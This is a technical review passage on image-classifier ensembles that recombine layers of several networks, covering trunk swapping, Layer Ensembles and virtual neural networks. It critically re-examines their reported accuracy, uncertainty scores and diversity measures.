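Shen and Cremers point out that random selection gives each network a different subset of the images in every epoch. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because over 1,000 epochs every network is trained on every image hundreds of times. Averaging the gradients over five paths also makes each network's updates smaller and more irregular, which may keep the networks further apart, but no reported experiment tests this.

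Shen and Cremers' results don't show that recombining parts is better than training five networks separately. Another group could test this with their published experiment scripts, by training a deep ensemble for 1,000 epochs per member and comparing it with trunk swapping.

### Making the paths agree

Because a part receives gradients from many different paths, those gradients can pull it in conflicting directions. The consistency loss is meant to reduce the conflict. For each batch, the system runs several paths in turn on the same images and trains each path to match both the correct label and the prediction of the path before it. If p is the path's prediction, q the previous path's prediction and y the correct class, the loss is

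−ln p_y + Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

where the sum, over all classes c, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. Only p can change at this step, and a short calculation gives the value that minimizes the loss:

p_c = (q_c + 1)/2 for the correct class, and p_c = q_c/2 for every other class

Each path's target is halfway between the label and the previous path's prediction. If the previous path gave "cat" a probability of 60% and the picture does show a cat, the target is 80% rather than 100%. If the path reaches 80%, the next path's target is 90%. A path whose prediction is far from the label therefore makes the next one less confident.

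Shen and Cremers measured the effect on the individual networks of the whole-network version:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one network | 89.64% | 90.26% |
| NLL of one network | 0.356 | 0.306 |
| Average divergence between two networks | 0.0077 | 0.0052 |
| Accuracy of the average | 94.95% | 94.81% |
| NLL of the average | 0.160 | 0.155 |

The individual networks became more accurate and about a third less diverse. The two effects nearly cancelled out for the average, whose accuracy fell slightly while its NLL improved.

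Shen and Cremers write that the consistency loss consistently improves performance, but in their results the accuracy of averaged predictions was lower with the loss for all five sizes of part, by 0.03 to 0.18 points. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain why all five are in the same direction. NLL improved for layers and whole networks and got worse for the other three sizes.

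"Deep Combinatorial Aggregation" measures diversity only between complete networks. It describes trunk swapping as giving more varied predictions than a deep ensemble, but it doesn't report how much the paths differ, so this claim rests mainly on the number of possible paths.

### Averaging the versions of each layer

After joint training, the system can also average the weights of all M versions of each layer:

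W̄_l = (1/M) · Σ_m W_l(m)

Averaging the versions of each layer produces one ordinary network, with the storage and computation of a single network at prediction time. With five versions of each layer and the consistency loss, it reached 93.37% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.64% for standard training. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights that one network passes through late in its training, reached 93.27% and had a better NLL (0.217 against 0.236). SWA needs a special learning-rate schedule and an extra update of the normalization layers, while averaging layer versions needs neither. But if the rule for five sub-models applied here too, averaging layer versions required 25 times as much training as a standard network.

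The single averaged network was practically as accurate as the averaged predictions of many paths, which reached 93.39%. The two methods would give identical outputs in a network without nonlinear steps, and they give similar outputs in an ordinary network when the paths have similar weights. Layer swapping therefore seems to have produced paths that behave much alike, as the two-weight example suggests. Running many paths still gave better probabilities, with an NLL of 0.219 compared with 0.236 for the single network.

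Weight averaging worked for channels and layers but failed for blocks, trunks and whole networks, where the averaged network was considerably worse than a standard one. The example of cats and trucks shows why. Averaging the first layers of A and B gives two identical units, each responding half to fur and half to wheels. Averaging the second layers makes both scores depend equally on both units. The averaged network therefore gives "cat" and "truck" the same score for every picture, even though A and B each classify perfectly. With blocks, the averaged network still did much better than guessing, because the neurons can change order only inside a block, not on the main route that connects the blocks.

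Averaging two layers can fail even when they can be swapped. *No Free Swap* (2026) examines layers of transformers, the networks behind language models, that compute similar functions and can replace one another. Averaging their weights failed, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence 51 times worse.

Fournier and colleagues exchanged individual weights, a smaller unit than a channel. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained several networks in parallel from the same starting point and shuffled about one weight in 2,000 between them at each step. Without these exchanges, averaging the predictions of ten ResNet-18s gave 84.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but averaging their weights gave only 1.00%, the level of guessing. With the exchanges, the figures were 82.43% and 82.31%. Making the networks compatible thus lowered the ensemble's accuracy by nearly two points. When Fournier and colleagues varied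 the rate of exchange, the weight-averaged network jumped from failure to the ensemble's level rather than improving gradually.

The loss was proportionally greater on ImageNet, with five ResNet-50s and a higher rate of exchange. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks gave 76.68% accuracy. The single network made by averaging weights after the exchanges reached 74.59%, barely above the roughly 74.5% of one separately trained network.

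## Layer Ensembles (2022): sharing computation and choosing which paths to use

Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, also recombined layers to get better estimates of uncertainty. Averaging many paths normally means running many complete networks. They reduced the computation by running layers only once for all the paths that begin with them, and by using a selection procedure to pick a small set of paths that work well together.

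As in random layer sampling, each training step runs a few paths and corrects the average of their predictions. A step can leave out some versions of a layer, because all of them get trained over enough steps.

### Two older ensembles as special cases

A designer can turn this system into other kinds of ensemble by restricting its paths. If it uses only M paths that share no layers, it is a deep ensemble. The restriction must also apply during training, because layers trained in many combinations are no longer parts of M independent networks.

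An ensemble has a shared trunk if its first few layers have only one version each and the rest have M. Valdenegro-Toro built such ensembles for robots, which need uncertainty estimates quickly, in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (2019). He trained one complete network, froze its early layers as the trunk, then trained further sets of late layers on the trunk's output. The trunk runs once per image, however many sets of late layers follow it. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this cut computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 compared with a deep ensemble and raised the error by around 2%. Hofman and colleagues still include a version with ten final layers on one trunk in their 2026 benchmark.

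The weakness of a shared trunk is that every member inherits its faults. Valdenegro-Toro trained ten such ensembles and found that their errors closely followed the errors of their trunks. In another test, he trained ensembles on house numbers and measured how well they recognized CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. With 15 members, the AUROC was 0.973 for the shared trunk and 0.996 for a deep ensemble. With one member, both methods are an ordinary network, yet the AUROCs were 0.655 and 0.787. Single training runs therefore varied a great deal, and an unlucky trunk may explain part of the gap between the 15-member ensembles.

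Layer Ensembles also allow anything in between, such as two versions of the first layer and five of the last. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis leave these mixtures to future work.

### Running the paths as a tree

Take a network with three layers and two sub-models, A and B, and write ABA for the path that uses A's first layer, B's second and A's third. Suppose the system has to run BAB, AAB, ABA, BAA and AAA. Run separately, these five paths take 15 layer evaluations. The algorithm first sorts them alphabetically, which puts paths with the same opening next to each other:

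AAA, AAB, ABA, BAA, BAB

It then works through the list:

1. Run A's first layer on the input. The output serves the first three paths.
2. Pass that output through A's second layer, then pass the result through both third layers. This completes AAA and AAB.
3. Return to the output of A's first layer and pass it through B's second layer and A's third. This completes ABA, and the system can delete everything it computed from A's first layer except the three predictions.
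4. Run B's first layer, then A's second, then both third layers. This completes BAA and BAB.

The first layer runs twice, the second three times and the third five times, which makes 10 layer evaluations instead of 15. The computation branches like a tree, with the input at the root and one prediction at the end of each branch.

Two paths can share computation only before the first layer at which they differ. AAA and BAA both use A's second and third layers, but those layers receive different inputs in the two paths, so the system has to run them twice.

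### How much the sharing saves

Running all M³ paths through a three-layer network separately takes 3M³ layer evaluations. If paths reuse the computation they have in common, the first layer needs M evaluations, the second M² and the third M³.

| Sub-models (M) | Paths | Evaluations without sharing | Evaluations with sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 39 | 2.1 |
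| 5 | 125 | 375 | 155 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 729 | 2,187 | 819 | 2.7 |

The ratio approaches 3 as M increases but never reaches it, because the last layer must run once for every path. If L layers each take the same amount of computation, sharing always reduces the total by less than a factor of L.

Oleksiienko and Iosifidis nevertheless measured a speed-up of up to 19 times with a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits. Their hardware reached its limit at nine sub-models, which give 9⁴ = 6,561 paths. A speed-up above 4 is possible if the last layer is much cheaper than the others. Oleksiienko, Tran and Iosifidis (2022), in *Variational Neural Networks*, used a digit classifier with three convolution layers and one linear layer, and the speed test probably used the same design. If the linear layer takes 1% of the computation, each convolution layer takes 33% and M is 9, sharing reduces the total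 to

0.01 + 0.33/9 + 0.33/81 + 0.33/729 ≈ 0.051

of its former value, a speed-up of about 19.5. These shares are only an illustration, but they show that the 19 depends on where a network does most of its work.

Memory use also fell because the system can delete each intermediate output once its branch is complete. These measurements exclude the weights of the M networks, all of which must still be stored.

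The saving is much smaller for a random sample of paths through a deep network, because the paths soon diverge. Ten random paths through the 19 layers of ResNet-20, with two sub-models, take about 167 layer evaluations on average instead of 190, a saving of 12%. Running all 524,288 paths would take about a million layer evaluations even with sharing, the same as running about 55,000 separate networks.

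A designer could save more computation by choosing paths that share more of their early layers. But those paths would probably also make more similar errors, so averaging their predictions would help less.

### Scoring the uncertainty

Uncertainty estimates are hard to judge because real data rarely come with a correct answer for how uncertain a model should be. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using synthetic data. They drew a random function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process they chose describes the behaviour of an infinitely wide neural network with two hidden layers. They then evaluated the function at random inputs and added noise to produce training data. Because they knew how the data were generated, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact mean and variance that an ideal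 learner would predict at any new input.

The system under test also supplies a mean and a variance, calculated from the outputs of its paths. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis score it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions, averaged over the inputs. If the system predicts mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence at one input is

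ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

A lower score is better, and zero means a perfect match. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a system with the right mean but half the standard deviation scores 0.32. A system with the right standard deviation but a mean of 1 scores 0.5.

Osband and colleagues write the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives overconfident systems a much higher score. A system with the correct mean but a tenth of the correct standard deviation scores 1.8 by the formula above and 47 by theirs. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis built on the published code of Osband and colleagues, so their experiments may have used either direction.

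The test used inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, three amounts of training data and three levels of noise, with ten random seeds for each combination. Layer Ensembles also tested adding the output of an untrained network to every path. This network has its own M versions of each layer, and each path uses the same-numbered versions in both networks. Training can cancel the random additions near the training data but not far from it, so the paths disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. The additions made the score about twice as good for every number of sub-models tested.

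Layer Ensembles scored better than deep ensembles with the same number of sub-models, and did well with as few as three sub-models. Osband and colleagues had found that the best of the standard methods they compared was a deep ensemble of 30 networks, which also had untrained additions. Dropout did about ten times worse than a model that ignores the data and always predicts mean 0 and variance 1.

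### Choosing the paths

With five sub-models and three layers there are 125 paths. Oleksiienko and Iosifidis ranked them with a greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. The procedure starts with the single best path on validation data, which are examples held back from training. It then tries each remaining path as an addition to the set, keeps the one that gives the best score for the whole set, and repeats. (Their formulas maximize the score, which must be a slip because lower is better.)

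Choosing 36 paths this way requires scoring 3,870 sets, whereas there are about 3 × 10³¹ ways to choose 36 paths from 125. The scoring also takes little computation, since each path has to process the validation data only once.

The score on separate test data improved until the set contained 36 paths, then got worse as the remaining 89 were added. With 20 paths, it was 6% worse than at the peak but twice as good as the score of a deep ensemble of 30 networks. The 20 paths need the storage of five networks instead of 30, and they run at least 1.5 times faster because there are fewer of them. Sharing computation between paths should make them faster still. If the 20 paths overlapped as much as randomly chosen ones, they would take about 40 layer evaluations, compared with 90 for the deep ensemble.

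This comparison favours Layer Ensembles because only their members were chosen from a larger set. A deep ensemble could also start larger and keep its best 20 or 30 members, but it would have to train and store every candidate.

More seriously, the selection procedure scores each set of paths using the reference answer, which is the ideal mean and variance at each validation input. These values are available only because the data are synthetic. With real data, the procedure would need a different score, such as the negative log-likelihood of the validation labels, and it is unknown whether paths chosen that way would do as well.

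### Why the score peaks at 36 paths

The peak mostly reflects the order in which the paths were added, so it is weak evidence against the claim that more paths are better. For example, suppose the correct value is 10 and four paths output 12, 8, 14 and 14. The table gives the squared error of the average as paths are added, first in greedy order and then as the mean over all possible orders.

| Paths averaged | Greedy order | Random order |
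|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each path added in random order reduces the error. In greedy order, the error falls to zero with two paths, because the errors of 12 and 8 cancel, and then rises as the remaining paths are added. Both columns end at the same value because both orders end with the same set of paths.

Martínez-Muñoz, Hernández-Lobato and Suárez (2009), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Pruning Techniques Based on Ordered Aggregation*, describe this pattern for ensembles of decision trees. When trees are added in random order, the error usually falls to a plateau, whereas in a well-chosen order it drops below that level and then rises back to it. They report that keeping the first 20% to 40% of the trees works well, and 36 of 125 paths, or 29%, is within that range. *Pruning variable selection ensembles* (2017) reports the same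 rise and decline in accuracy for variable selection ensembles with 300 members.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that adding members never makes the expected loss worse if the members are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the loss is convex, as squared error and negative log-likelihood are. Their proof treats the average of N members as the average of N smaller averages, each of which leaves out one member. With a convex loss, the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Randomly drawn paths are interchangeable, but paths in a greedy list aren't, because their order depends on how well they performed.

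The theorem doesn't cover the error rate, which isn't a convex loss. Mattei and Garreau tested a skin cancer classifier that averaged random dropout networks. As they added networks, the negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend. The classifier became more likely to label an image correctly if the full average did so, and less likely if it didn't.

The divergence score isn't covered either, because it depends on the spread of the outputs as well as their average. Suppose the reference has mean 0 and variance 1, and two paths output −1 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so the divergence is zero. Adding a third path that outputs 0 lowers the variance to 0.67 and raises the divergence to 0.04, even though that path matches the reference mean and so has no error. Part of the decline after 36 paths may therefore come from a worse match in spread, with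 no loss of accuracy.

Oleksiienko and Iosifidis found that using fewer randomly chosen paths made the score slightly worse, which agrees with the usual plateau. Having many possible paths helps here in a different way, by giving the selection procedure more candidates. Recombining the layers of five separately trained networks gives it 125 candidates instead of five. In a deep network, the procedure could examine only a sample of the candidates, because running 10¹⁴ paths on validation data is impossible.

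The best set size also won't carry over to other tasks, because 36 is the peak of a curve averaged over many synthetic problems. Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues warn that the best size on the selection data can differ from the best size on new data. However, they found that the error curve usually had a broad minimum, and the 6% difference between 20 and 36 paths suggests the same is true here.

### Small networks and a fixed list

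The uncertainty results come only from three-layer networks on synthetic regression, and the speed results come from a four-layer digit classifier. Oleksiienko and colleagues found in earlier work on other uncertainty methods that accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 roughly followed the results on synthetic data. That is some reason to trust the score, but in Shen and Cremers's tests with ResNet-20, layer swapping was less accurate than a deep ensemble. The synthetic test may not reveal this problem, because a path through three layers crosses at most two boundaries between sub-models.

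Oleksiienko and Iosifidis did not test adversarial attacks. Always averaging the same 20 selected paths would remove the randomness that several earlier defences relied on, and an attacker with the weights could compute the exact gradient of that average. The tree would reduce the attacker's computation too. Drawing a few of these 20 paths for each query would help only if attacks transferred poorly between them, and the selection procedure does not measure transfer.

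## Virtual neural networks (2026): hundreds of fixed recombinations trained together

Hurtik and colleagues wanted to raise accuracy by adding computation without storing more weights. Like Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, they average the outputs of a fixed set of paths, which they call virtual networks. But they draw the set at random before training starts, and train only those paths. Most of their systems have 10 or 20 paths through two sub-models, and the largest has 500 paths through five.

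The paper is dated 2026, but the experiments are probably older. *Vybrané publikace* (2025), a publication list from the researchers' Czech institute, lists the paper as a forthcoming 2024 journal article.

### One loss for the whole list

Every path on the list processes every batch of images. If f_k is the output of path k, F the average of all N outputs and y the correct label, training minimizes

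loss(F, y) + ω · Σ_k loss(f_k, y)

The first term trains the average, and the second trains each path to be right by itself. An automatic search found that ω = 0.15 worked best.

Dividing by the total weight, 1 + ωN, turns this into a blend that Jeffares and colleagues also studied:

β · loss(F, y) + (1 − β) · (1/N) Σ_k loss(f_k, y), with β = 1/(1 + ωN)

Training minimizes each member's own loss at β = 0 and only the loss of the ensemble's average at β = 1. Jeffares and colleagues found that learner collusion typically appeared only as β approached 1. With ω = 0.15, β is 0.4 for ten paths and 0.25 for twenty, so collusion is unlikely to be a problem.

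Such a blend does not help every network. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, tested it on CIFAR-100 with ensembles that shared no weights. An ensemble of sixteen small networks had an error rate of 25.0% at β = 0 (separate training), 23.5% at β = 0.5 and 29.6% at β = 1. An ensemble of four larger networks did best with separate training, with error rates of 17.8%, 18.8% and 22.1% at the same three settings. Hurtik and colleagues likewise report that their method helps small networks most, with little or no improvement for medium and large ones.

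### What a shared block receives

With two sub-models and 20 paths, each version of a block is on ten paths on average, and its update is the sum of the gradients from all of them. Suppose the outputs are probabilities and the loss is the usual negative logarithm. If path k gives the correct class a probability of p_k, and the average over all paths is P, simple calculus gives the strength with which training pushes p_k upwards:

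1/(N·P) + ω/p_k

With 20 paths and P = 0.8, the ensemble term is 0.06 for every path. The individual term is 0.19 for a path that also gives 0.8 and 0.75 for a path that gives only 0.2, so it pushes hardest on the paths that give the lowest values.

A fixed list of paths can leave some stored blocks unused and therefore untrained. With ten paths, the probability that all of them take a given block from the same sub-model is 1 in 512, and the probability that this happens for at least one of ResNet-20's 11 blocks is about 2%. With 20 paths, the risk is negligible.

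Hurtik and colleagues attribute the benefit of sharing blocks to the varied inputs each shared block receives. If two paths have different first blocks but the same second block, the second block receives two different sets of feature maps for the same photograph and has to work with both. They compare this to data augmentation, in which a network trains on shifted or flipped copies of each image so that it doesn't overfit to details. Here the earlier blocks create the variation, and they expect more of it in deeper networks with more paths.

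Each block's inputs vary less than in ordinary augmentation, where random shifts and flips keep producing new copies of an image. The first block receives the same image on every path. The last block could follow any of 1,024 combinations of earlier blocks, but on a list of 20 paths each version of it follows only about ten, which stay the same throughout training. Redrawing the list for every batch would be an easy way to test whether more varied inputs help.

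### Accuracy and cost

On CIFAR-10, 20 paths through two ResNet-20s reach 93.40% accuracy, compared with 92.76% for an average of two separately trained networks and 93.42% for an average of four. The recombined system has 0.54 million weights, half as many as the four networks. But it takes 230 seconds instead of 72 to train for one epoch, and 53 milliseconds instead of 15 to classify a batch of 50 images.

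For a network this small, the method saves only about 2 MB of storage at four bytes per weight, while memory use during prediction rises from 1.41 to 1.82 GB. The method saves more on EfficientNet B0, which has 15 times as many weights. Ten paths need 3.35 GB during prediction, compared with 12.01 GB for four separate networks, although running the four one after another would use less. Training the ten paths takes 34.20 GB, compared with 5.66 GB for a single network.

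Hurtik and colleagues also averaged two independently trained systems of ten paths each. Together these store four ResNet-20s, the same number as the four-member deep ensemble, and reach 93.86% accuracy compared with the ensemble's 93.42%. This is their best evidence that recombination improves accuracy for a given amount of storage, but the two systems took more than three times as long to train as the ensemble. A comparison at equal training time would need an ensemble of about 13 separate ResNet-20s, which they do not report.

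Other methods get much of an ensemble's benefit with far less computation. *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing* (2021) compares several on CIFAR-10, using a larger network that is 96.0% accurate alone and 96.6% accurate in an ensemble of four. MIMO, which trains three subnetworks inside one network, reaches 96.4% with no more training computation than a single network.

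The next table gives accuracy for the other networks that Hurtik and colleagues tested. In long-tailed CIFAR-100, some classes have 100 times as many training images as others, and the rarest classes have about five each.

| Network and data | One network | Two separate | Four separate | Recombined (paths) | Best single path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.70% | 92.76% | 93.42% | 93.40% (20) | 92.10% |
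| MobileNetV3 small, CIFAR-10 | 70.26% | 73.28% | 73.15% | 80.46% (20) | 75.44% |
| ConvNextV1 atto, CIFAR-10 | 78.59% | 79.90% | 81.05% | 83.61% (20) | 81.11% |
| EfficientNet B0, CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 95.54% | 95.89% | 95.72% (10) | 95.03% |
| ResNet-20, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 37.23% | 39.53% | 41.34% | 40.66% (20) | 39.47% |
| EfficientNet B0, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 42.13% | 44.59% | 45.99% | 44.93% (20) | 43.16% |

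All the recombined systems beat two separately trained networks. Hurtik and colleagues conclude that four separate networks are needed to match two recombined ones, but three separate EfficientNets are enough, scoring 95.88% on CIFAR-10 and 45.28% on long-tailed CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, ten paths through two EfficientNet B2s reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for one network. The comparison doesn't include a deep ensemble, so any two-member ensemble might gain the same two points. Both networks trained for only 35 epochs and scored well below the 76.1% that *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing* reports for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the gain might also change with longer training.

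### More paths or better-trained paths

Going from ten paths to twenty added only 0.10 points for ResNet-20, but 4.6 for MobileNetV3 and 2.8 for ConvNextV1. Most of the MobileNetV3 gain evidently came from better-trained individual paths rather than from averaging, because the best single path improved even more, from 68.93% to 75.44%. Each block received gradients from twice as many paths, and the individual losses had more weight, since β fell from 0.4 to 0.25.

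MobileNetV3 also had plenty of room to improve. It has almost six times as many weights as ResNet-20 but is 21 points less accurate on the same images. Hurtik and colleagues enlarged the images for EfficientNet to the size it was designed for but don't mention doing this for MobileNetV3, so the small images may have lowered its accuracy.

In another experiment they trained two ResNet-20s for 80 epochs with 2 to 30 paths. The correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was 0.95 for systems with up to 10 paths, 0.80 for up to 20 and 0.62 for up to 30, as expected if accuracy levels off. They kept ω constant, so β fell from 0.77 with 2 paths to 0.18 with 30, and the training objective changed along with the number of paths. Keeping β constant would separate their effects.

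The 500-path system, which the paper calls a "curiosity", was stopped after 60 epochs, while its accuracy was still rising. Training time grows in proportion to the number of paths, so scaling up from the 20-path system gives an estimate of about an hour and a half per epoch.

### Disagreement and divergence

Hurtik and colleagues measured the disagreement rate and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both averaged over the members of a system. Each table cell lists the disagreement rate first.

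| Network and data | Two separate networks | Recombined paths |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.09, 0.13 | 0.08, 0.30 |
| MobileNetV3 small, CIFAR-10 | 0.24, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.10 |
| ConvNextV1 atto, CIFAR-10 | 0.19, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0, CIFAR-10 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.22 |
| ResNet-20, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 0.52, 0.33 | 0.29, 0.05 |
| EfficientNet B0, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 0.44, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.06 |

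The paper summarizes these results as showing lower disagreement and higher divergence than deep ensembles. This is true of only two of the six rows, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet on long-tailed CIFAR-100. In the other three CIFAR-10 rows, the paths disagree about twice as often as separate networks do.

Paths can disagree often simply because they are inaccurate. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) divides disagreement by the error rate because classifiers that guess at random would otherwise look the most diverse. Two classifiers can give different labels only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The ten-path MobileNetV3 system had a disagreement of 0.64, so its paths must have an average error rate of at least 32%, which makes the average path less accurate than an ordinary MobileNetV3. Ten paths through ConvNextV1 had a disagreement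 of 0.56, so their average accuracy is at most 72%, compared with 78.59% for one network.

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the paths seem more alike than separate networks. Disagreement divided by the error rate is about 0.83 for two separate ResNet-20s and at most 0.48 for the paths. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is roughly 1.1 for separate networks and at most 1.0 for the paths, so there the paths disagree nearly as much as separate networks, although they share half their blocks on average.

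The divergence figures are harder to trust. Two separate MobileNetV3s disagree on 24% of images but have a divergence of 0.00, which means the average is below 0.005. In a two-class task, each network would have to give its chosen class only about 55% probability on every image where their labels differ, which is implausible for a quarter of the test set. *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing*, from which Hurtik and colleagues took both measures, reports a disagreement of 0.032 and a divergence of 0.086 for an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10.

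Hurtik and colleagues infer from the low disagreement and high divergence that their system is less overconfident when it is wrong. It is at least as likely to be more overconfident. If one path gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and another gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.08. If they give 99% and 1%, it is 4.5. For the same rate of disagreement, higher divergence can therefore come from more confident mistakes. Measuring expected calibration error would test this directly.

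### Whether the paths collapse into one

All the paths might end up computing the same function, since they share blocks with one another and train on the same images and labels. Hurtik and colleagues considered whether the divergence between paths would fall to zero, level off above zero, or fall and later rise again. In the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, it levelled off above zero.

They argue that making the paths any more alike would raise the loss of the whole ensemble. That may be right, but a falling learning rate can also produce a plateau. In their main experiments they divide the learning rate by ten at epochs 120, 160 and 185, after which the weights hardly change. This experiment also combined the paths by multiplying their outputs, while the main results come from systems that average them. Webb and colleagues found that with similar multiplication and β = 1, one network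 can determine nearly all of the ensemble's output while the others barely train. Divergence would then stay high because the other networks were undertrained. The individual losses should prevent this here. The disagreement of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 is better evidence against a collapse, because it comes from an averaging system and shows that the paths give different labels.

Hurtik and colleagues add that a collapse would require all the paths to start out identical, and put the probability of this at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The correct figure for 20 paths through 11 blocks is about 10⁻⁶³, because 19 paths would all have to match the first. But different starting points don't rule out a collapse, since training could still make two versions of a block alike.

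### Three changes that did not help

Hurtik and colleagues got worse results when they spaced the paths evenly. To space them, their algorithm numbers all the combinations, picks numbers at equal intervals and reads each chosen number as a path, with one digit per block.

The way the algorithm chooses paths may explain the failure, though no reported experiment tests this. For 20 paths through 11 blocks of two sub-models, A and B, the algorithm takes multiples of 2,048/21 and writes them in binary. The first two paths are AAAABBAAAAB and AAABBAAAABB. Fractions with a denominator of 21 repeat every six binary digits, so on every path block 7 comes from the same sub-model as block 1, block 8 from the same one as block 2, and so on up to block 11. Only six of the 11 choices are independent. Equally spaced numbers can also produce similar paths, and the first two share eight blocks. With ten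 paths, the pattern repeats only after ten blocks, so the problem should be much smaller.

They also tried adding a reward for diversity to the loss, and the system then did no better than guessing. They took the idea from Zhang, Liu and Yan (2020), in *The Diversified Ensemble Neural Network*, who had used it successfully with four modules that shared most of their layers. For two-class outputs q of +1 or −1, that design measures diversity as

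1 − (1/N) Σ q_i q_j, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

This equals 2 − N if all the members agree and 2 if they are evenly split, so the reward for splitting evenly is 4 with four members and 20 with twenty. If Hurtik and colleagues used the formula unchanged, this reward could easily have outweighed the individual losses, which they multiply by only 0.15.

Jeffares and colleagues describe another way a diversity reward can fail. Setting β above 1 in their blend rewards diversity more than the ensemble loss alone does, and they prove that the total loss then has no lower limit. Training can keep lowering the loss by making one path more and more wrong. With two paths and β = 1.5, the loss is 0 if both give the correct class a probability of 1. It falls to −0.13 if one of them gives 0.01 instead, and to −1.26 if that path gives 0.0001.

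Milder rewards for diversity can also do harm. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports results from nearly 600 ensembles trained with rewards or penalties for diversity. Rewarding diversity improved ensembles of very small networks such as ResNet-8 but made ensembles of ResNet-18s worse. The paper attributes the harm to confident, correct predictions, which make up most of a large network's output. If two members both give the right answer with 99% confidence, they can differ more only if at least one gets worse. Penalizing diversity was often harmless for large networks. Similarly, Shen and Cremers' consistency loss made paths more alike with little effect on accuracy.

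Hurtik and colleagues conclude that diversity arises by itself when the ensemble needs it. Their failed run fits that view but doesn't establish it, because a smaller or better-scaled reward might have worked.

The third change was to replace the two paths with the highest training loss every 200 epochs and restart the learning rate. Overall accuracy did not improve. They assume this is because even the weaker paths contribute something. Another possible reason is that a replacement path consists of the same stored blocks as the path it replaces, so the exchange changes little.

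### Best runs and best paths

Most of the accuracies are the best of several runs, ten for ResNet-20 and five each for MobileNetV3 and ConvNextV1. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so if the standard deviation is 0.2 points, reporting the best run adds about 0.3 points. This matters little when the two systems being compared vary equally, but otherwise it favours the more variable one. The EfficientNet results on CIFAR-10 come from a single run each, so the lead of 0.18 points over two separate networks may be due to chance.

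The best single path's score benefits from a second selection. Hurtik and colleagues evaluated every path and reported the most accurate. They describe only a training set and a test set for CIFAR-10, so they probably chose the path by its test accuracy. The best of 20 equally good paths typically scores 1.9 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, selection alone adds almost 0.6 points, more than the path's 0.40-point lead over an ordinary ResNet-20. Choosing the path on separate validation images would remove this advantage.

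Hurtik and colleagues state that even the best path is not always better than an ordinary network. The best of the ten MobileNetV3 paths scored 68.93%, compared with 70.26% for one network trained alone.

The comparison networks also look undertrained. The best ResNet-20 path, at 92.10%, beats all of the larger ResNets that Hurtik and colleagues tested, including one with 164 layers that scored 91.58%. Shen and Cremers reached 92.64% with an ordinary ResNet-20 and 93.27% with stochastic weight averaging, which scored only 91.35% in the tests by Hurtik and colleagues. Joint training may therefore be compensating for a poor training recipe, and the gain could be smaller with a better one.

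### Robustness without an attack

Hurtik and colleagues write that the varied inputs make a block more robust "against noise or adversarial perturbations", but their experiments test neither adversarial attacks nor corrupted images. The variation a block sees comes from the differences between two trained sub-models, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

Cai and colleagues' tests of Ensemble-in-One provide some indirect evidence. Recombining layers alone improved accuracy on ordinary images but hardly changed accuracy under transfer attack. This fits the idea that recombination reduces overfitting, but gives little reason to expect it to protect against attack.

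A standard PGD attack at 8/255 would be a simple test of the claim. It can be run unchanged because the system, like Layer Ensembles, always averages the same paths.
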